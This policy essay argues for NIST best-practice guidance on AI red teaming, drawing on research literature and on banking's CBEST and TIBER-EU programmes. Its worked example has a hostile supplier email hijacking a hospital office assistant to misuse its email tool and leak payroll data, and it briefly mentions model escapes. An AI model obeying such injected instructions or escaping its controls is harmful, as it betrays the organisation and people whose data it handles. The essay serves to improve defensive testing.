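A best-practice document would give red teams a published method that NIST could revise. It would bind no one unless a law or contract adopted it. Researchers and companies have wanted one for several years. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 workshop whose speakers included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Hugging Face. It concluded that the field "must move toward standards and best-practices around red-teaming". At the time, NIST expected a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help it write such guidelines, under the executive order that President Trump later revoked.

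NIST-style best practices with common rules for agreeing on a red-teaming test and reporting it would be useful now, but a common rule for which results are good enough would probably do harm.

### What common practice would improve

Outsiders currently can't compare AI red-teaming exercises. In the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, two developers mentioned six or seven months of testing before release, while members of the public in other exercises spent 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found, and none came with complete costs. Testers found problems in all six cases, but no developer decided against releasing its model. Readers can't tell whether the problems were minor, or whether the developers fixed them or released the models anyway.

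Buyers have a similar difficulty. Suppose a hospital asks the maker of the office assistant for a red-team test, and the maker gets quotes of $15,000 and $60,000. The cheaper firm may plan to run an automated tool against the model for two days, while the other plans to spend three weeks attacking the mailbox, permissions and servers as well. If both firms describe the work only as "AI red teaming", the maker has good reason to choose the cheaper one, and the hospital may never learn how the two tests differed. With a common specification, the hospital could state which parts of the product the testers must attack and what their report must contain.

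Shared practices would also save each client and red team from having to work out their duties from scratch. The office assistant's maker may never have hired a red team, so it may not think to ask who will tell the model's developer about a flaw, or when the testers may publish. Sinha and colleagues have drawn up a short list of paired duties that could be the basis for a template. Such a template would help small companies most, since large ones have lawyers and security staff who regularly negotiate these agreements.

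A best-practices document could also extend testing from the model to the whole system, an approach the 2024 workshop favoured. Sinha and colleagues provide the main numerical evidence that many red teams don't yet test whole systems.

### What 168 papers show about practice

Their evidence comes from an earlier literature review, which several of them wrote with others at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). None of the 99 papers on AI red teams in that review reported a pre-engagement stage, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of conventional software. The 69 papers on cyber red teams covered these stages better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

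If the 99 papers were a random sample of a larger published literature, these zero counts would put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of that literature reporting a pre-engagement stage. The corresponding bound for attacks on AI components in the cyber literature would be about 4%.

Published papers are much less informative about what red teams do at work. Academics publish new attacks, and a reviewer would probably cut a page about contract negotiations. Commercial testers often can't publish anything because their reports to clients are confidential. A researcher who attacks a downloaded model on her own computer has no host organisation to negotiate with, so her paper isn't flawed for omitting a pre-engagement stage.

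The way reviewers sort papers can also produce part of such a split. If reviewers count a paper as AI red teaming because it reports an attack on a model, every paper in that group will report one. A cyber red teaming paper written before companies put language models into their products could hardly have reported an attack on such a model.

The count shows that someone who learns AI red teaming from research papers will read a lot about attacking models and almost nothing about organising an engagement. A best-practice document could fix that problem, whatever experienced teams already do in private. The count doesn't show how many commercial red teams skip these stages, or that skipping them causes tests to miss serious flaws.

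Much of the evidence for guidance also comes from one university. Feffer and Sinha are co-authors of both papers, and their colleague Hoda Heidari presented the findings from the six exercises at the 2024 workshop. In a March 2026 presentation, SEI (2026) again criticised generative AI red teaming for its narrow focus on the model and weak connection to real-world harm, but it cited its own earlier research. CSET's separate workshop, where participants agreed that no best practices existed, is more useful as independent support.

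### Whether AI is too different from other software

Sinha and colleagues disagree with people who think AI is too different from conventional software for cybersecurity's methods to apply. They argue that attackers ignore the distinction and that cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

Their reply is convincing about the scope of a test, but it goes too far in claiming that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind. Cloud computing moved familiar software onto someone else's machines, whereas a language model adds a component that can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. An email containing hostile instructions may fail to manipulate the model once and succeed on a later attempt, so a tester who tried each email only once, as if checking for an ordinary bug, could draw the wrong conclusion.

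The objection is much weaker for the parts of an engagement that don't depend on how the target works. Whether they are attacking a database or a model, testers need permission, a scope and a way to stop. A best-practices document could adopt cybersecurity's rules for these matters and leave room for different methods of attack and measurement. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly recommends that AI teams learn from cybersecurity, while acknowledging that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems.

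### Whether a document would go out of date

Attack methods change faster than NIST publishes guidance. A guide that listed the best jailbreaks of early 2024 would be nearly useless today, and developers could use even an up-to-date list to train their models to pass the test. Speakers at the Carnegie Mellon workshop warned that red teams must constantly keep up with new research.

But questions about how to plan and report a test stay useful longer than instructions for specific attacks. In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues published a bank of such questions. The questions cover which version of the model the team will test, which safeguards are on, what counts as success, whether the team's resources resemble a real attacker's, and who will see the report. Feffer and colleagues wrote mainly about chatbots and image generators, but a red team could use nearly all of their questions on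 an agent released this month.

NIST could therefore put the stable parts of the guidance in a main document that it revises every few years, and refer testers to sources that change more often, such as MITRE's monthly catalogue, for current attacks. NIST would still sometimes be late in adding new things to report, such as those already created by agents that remember earlier conversations and pass requests to one another.

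### Whether checklists produce "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues use the phrase "security theater" to criticize vague red teaming offered as a cure for everything. Critics of standards sometimes borrow the phrase, but Feffer and colleagues don't use it against checklists. They want "more top-down guidance and requirements", and their question bank is a kind of checklist.

There is still a real risk that people will fill in a form without testing seriously. Feffer and colleagues cite older work on cyber red teaming, which says that red teaming "is not an audit" because people who think they are being audited may share less about possible weaknesses. If engineers at the company that makes the office assistant expect to lose a contract over a bad report, they may not mention the old server that worries them.

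Badly chosen measures can also skew what testers look for. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues describe, testers with limited time kept attacking the same area because harmful output was easy to produce there. A standard that rewarded the number of successful attacks would encourage this. For example, a team could submit 200 versions of one prompt injection and never check whether the assistant's permissions were too broad.

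The best protection against superficial tests is to ask for information that would expose them. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports identify significant risks the team knowingly left untested. If the office assistant's report had to state "we did not test the email tool", a hospital could see the problem without knowing much about AI. A dishonest team could still lie, but it would have to make a specific false statement that a client could later use against it.

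### Whether a security document would neglect social harms

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that present practice concentrates on flaws in models and overlooks how AI affects people and institutions. It proposes red teaming through seven stages, starting before the system is built by asking whether the problem needs AI, and ending with the system's retirement. It also recommends that testers consider slower effects, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses public participation as a way to bring communities' concerns into the process.

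The office assistant, for example, might resist every hostile email and still harm employees if managers use its summaries to monitor them. A security red team could correctly report no serious security findings, but the hospital might mistake the report for general approval.

However, AI research has not generally favoured security over other harms. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers by type of risk, separating risks whose definition or seriousness is disputed, such as hate speech, from those they consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information.

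| Type of risk examined | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disputed only | 69 |
| Unacceptable in any context only | 19 |
| Both | 14 |
| Neither | 2 |

About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with disputed risks, and Feffer and colleagues think this takes attention away from other risks. Their categories don't match security and social harm exactly, and few of these papers would satisfy people who want testers to question a whole project. Still, based on these figures, a document on security would probably correct an imbalance in the research, though it could also create one in practice.

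NIST could limit the damage by putting "security" in the title and stating that the document doesn't cover discrimination, mental health or effects on work. Other kinds of testing may still lose funding if only security testing has a standard, because companies tend to spend money on what their customers can specify. The remedy would be separate guidance on those harms, written by people with the right expertise, because a single document covering everything would probably bring back the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues criticised.

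### Whether voluntary guidance has enough force

A developer that doesn't want a red team can ignore voluntary best practices. Buyers can require them in contracts, and a few laws give companies reasons to follow NIST's guidance, but neither helps when a developer sells directly to consumers who never read its test reports. An escaped model may also harm people who aren't the developer's customers.

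Voluntary guidance would do very little about developers who are determined to avoid scrutiny, so it isn't enough on its own, but it is still worth writing. It would help buyers who already want a serious test and don't know how to ask for one. A regulator that later wanted to require red teaming would first have to define it, and a tested voluntary document would provide a better definition than the broad one in the 2023 executive order.

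### Political pressure on NIST's centre

NIST's AI centre has the most relevant expertise in the US government, but it depends on an administration whose priorities can change quickly. Reports from June 2026 that the White House had restricted the centre's publications are based on a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June by Amrith Ramkumar, which cited unnamed sources.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, directed the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The centre was to continue its evaluations internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that numerous agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

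Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and another official on 26 June to ask that the centre be able to publish its research where possible. Budd (2026) cites the same Journal article, so his letter shows concern in Congress but does not independently confirm the instruction. The letter also describes how the new order moved some work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which were to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

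Later reporting supports the general picture. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April, officials hired a director and fired him within days (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). His replacement resigned after a few months.

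The centre has continued to publish some work, however. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute appeared in July, six weeks after the reported instruction. It helped publish ten practices for containing AI agents in October, and NIST released its draft on uplift in November. The disruption seems to have affected reports on particular models more than general guidance, which would include a red-teaming document.

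Other parts of NIST can do some of the work too. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July the agency launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A final document would also survive a change of policy better than an office would, as NIST's 2024 guidance outlasted the order that called for it. Companies could keep using the document even if nobody at NIST were allowed to revise it.

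The greater danger is that officials remove something important before publication, or never publish. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. Buyers can't write an unreleased framework into their contracts. NIST releases drafts for comment, which offers some protection because outsiders can compare the draft with the final version and ask why a section is missing. Working with an international standards body would offer more, since no single government could then withdraw the text.

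### What regulators standardised for banks

Banking offers the closest precedent for shared red-team practice. Since 2014, UK financial regulators have used the CBEST programme to test the cyber defences of important banks and other financial firms. CBEST uses threat-led penetration testing, in which testers study the attackers most likely to target a particular firm and use their methods on its live systems. *Building cyber resilience in practice* (2026), from Luxembourg's banking association ABBL, contrasts this approach with conventional penetration tests, which are usually short and limited in scope.

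The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which covers a firm's critical functions and the people, processes and technology that support them (*TIBER-EU Framework*, 2025). Twenty European countries have adopted it, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* page, and a firm operating in several of them may take part in a joint test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made threat-led testing mandatory for selected financial firms, and the ECB updated TIBER-EU in 2024 to match DORA's technical standards.

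These programmes standardise how people prepare, run and report a test. They leave the choice of attacks to the testers, who need to respond to current threats. A TIBER-EU test doesn't end in a pass or a fail. The summary report guidance in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) lists what firms should record, and most of those items would need only small changes for an AI product.

| TIBER-EU field | What a report on the office assistant might state |
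|---|---|
| Attack paths and techniques | A supplier's email hijacked the assistant, which then used its email tool |
| Flags (agreed targets) captured and not captured | The testers obtained the fake payroll but could not change an invoice |
| Detections by the defenders | The injection filter missed the email, and staff noticed after two hours |
| Leg-ups | The maker gave the testers the assistant's standing instructions |
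| Departures from the test plan | The testers skipped the shared drive because of an outage |
| Root causes | The assistant could email strangers without approval |
| Plan for remediation | Require approval first, then retrain the model |

A *leg-up* is help the host gives testers, for example when they get stuck. If the report lists this help, readers can judge how much easier it made the attack.

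Shared methods also let regulators learn from many tests at once. Each year the UK regulators combine findings from individual firms and publish the common weaknesses, so untested firms can look for the same ones. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* explains that this analysis uses results from both the penetration tests and the assessments of how well firms detected and responded to them. No one can produce a comparable annual account of AI products while each red team uses its own format and sends its report only to the client.

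### Whether testing made banks safer

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* calls CBEST "a highly effective regulatory assessment tool". But the regulators are judging their own programme, so their assessment is not enough to show that it is effective.

In CBEST's tenth year, regulators still found gaps in basic defences, according to FIN.'s *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* singles out weak controls on identity and slow or incomplete software updates. These findings show that the tests detect important problems. Regulators may still be finding gaps because firms don't fix them, because the firms tested were different, or because attackers improved and regulators raised their expectations. To find out whether CBEST reduced the number of successful attacks, researchers would have to compare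 tested firms with similar untested ones, which is difficult when regulators choose the most important firms for testing.

Research on a related exercise offers somewhat better evidence. Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, discuss the ECB's cyber stress tests, in which supervisors examine how banks would cope with a successful cyberattack. *ECB*, the consultancy iason's summary of the underlying study, reports that the sector's average cybersecurity spending rose by roughly 45%. Lagging banks increased their investment by about 80% relative to their peers, and some replaced outdated systems or kept more of their specialist staff.

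The result suggests that a common exercise can change what organisations do, although a stress test isn't a red-team exercise and higher spending doesn't necessarily make a bank more secure. It also supports the objection about voluntary guidance, because banks under the most intensive supervision responded most strongly. In the 2024 stress test, supervisors gave each bank individual feedback and planned to follow up (ECB, 2024). NIST has no supervisory authority over AI developers, so a document copied from TIBER-EU would probably achieve less unless customers or regulators checked what developers did after the report.

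The banks' experience is therefore good evidence that organisations can standardise red teaming across many firms and countries without fixing the attacks in advance, but only modest evidence that standardising it makes the firms safer.

### What a document could settle now

NIST could already write useful rules for the parts of an engagement that testers have long experience with, and should leave others open.

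| Component | Ready? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, including the parts left untested | Yes | Clients can describe a product's parts without knowing how to attack them |
| Rules of engagement and stopping conditions | Yes | Cyber red teams already use them, and the 2026 escapes showed where AI tests need more |
| Reporting fields | Yes | TIBER-EU and Feffer and colleagues' questions provide most of the list |
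| Template for reporting flaws to several companies | Yes, as a first version | Finders and developers need the same basic facts |
| Severity ratings | Provisionally | Existing scales don't handle unreliable attacks well |
| Number of repeated attempts | Provisionally | The right number depends on how rare and how harmful a failure would be |
| Required attacks | No | A fixed list would age quickly and developers could train on it |
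| Minimum effort | No | Nobody has shown how much testing different products need |
| Pass marks | No | The result depends too heavily on the attacker |

The document could include template rules of engagement for clients to adapt. The template should require the parties to name every company whose systems the test might touch, state what the model may and may not do, and say who can be reached at any hour to stop the test. It should also require them to agree before the test begins on who owns the logs, because a client that controls the logs can prevent others from checking an embarrassing result.

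Anyone who claims to follow the document should have to complete every reporting field, even if the answer is "unknown". In addition to the TIBER-EU fields, an AI report needs the details required to interpret an attack success rate, such as the model version and the number of attempts. It should also state the exercise's cost and the staff time it took. Feffer and colleagues point out that disclosing costs carries relatively little risk, and buyers could use the figures to judge whether a $15,000 quote is plausible.

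The document could also define three versions of a report, for the developer, the client and the public, and require each version to list what it leaves out.

### What it should leave open

A pass mark would be the most misleading part of a standard, though also the part most attractive to buyers. If NIST declared an assistant secure when fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, recent Gemini models would have passed against attacks saved from a competition but failed against Google DeepMind's stronger automated attacker. A developer could therefore pass by hiring a weak red team, and skilled red teams would lose business because their clients would fail more often.

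A single pass mark for the whole product would also treat failures with very different consequences alike. An assistant that misfiles 2% of messages is annoying, while one that sends patient records to 2% of the strangers who ask is unusable in a hospital. People also disagree about what counts as a failure. CSET found that this judgement was often "deeply subjective" for harmful output, although it is usually easier when testers can check whether a particular file was sent outside the organisation.

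Some narrower requirements can already be judged pass or fail. If the maker promises that the assistant will never email an outsider without approval, one unapproved email breaks the promise, however many attempts it took. The hospital could write that requirement into its contract and ask the red team to try to get the assistant to send such an email.

NIST could test a draft of the best practices before making it final. It could ask two qualified teams to use the draft to test the same product separately, then compare their scopes, findings and reports. The teams could find different attacks, but if a hospital buying the product couldn't tell from the reports which team had tested more thoroughly, the draft's reporting fields would need more work. A second comparison, with teams that didn't use the draft, could show whether following it helps testers find more serious flaws or only makes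 their reports easier to read.
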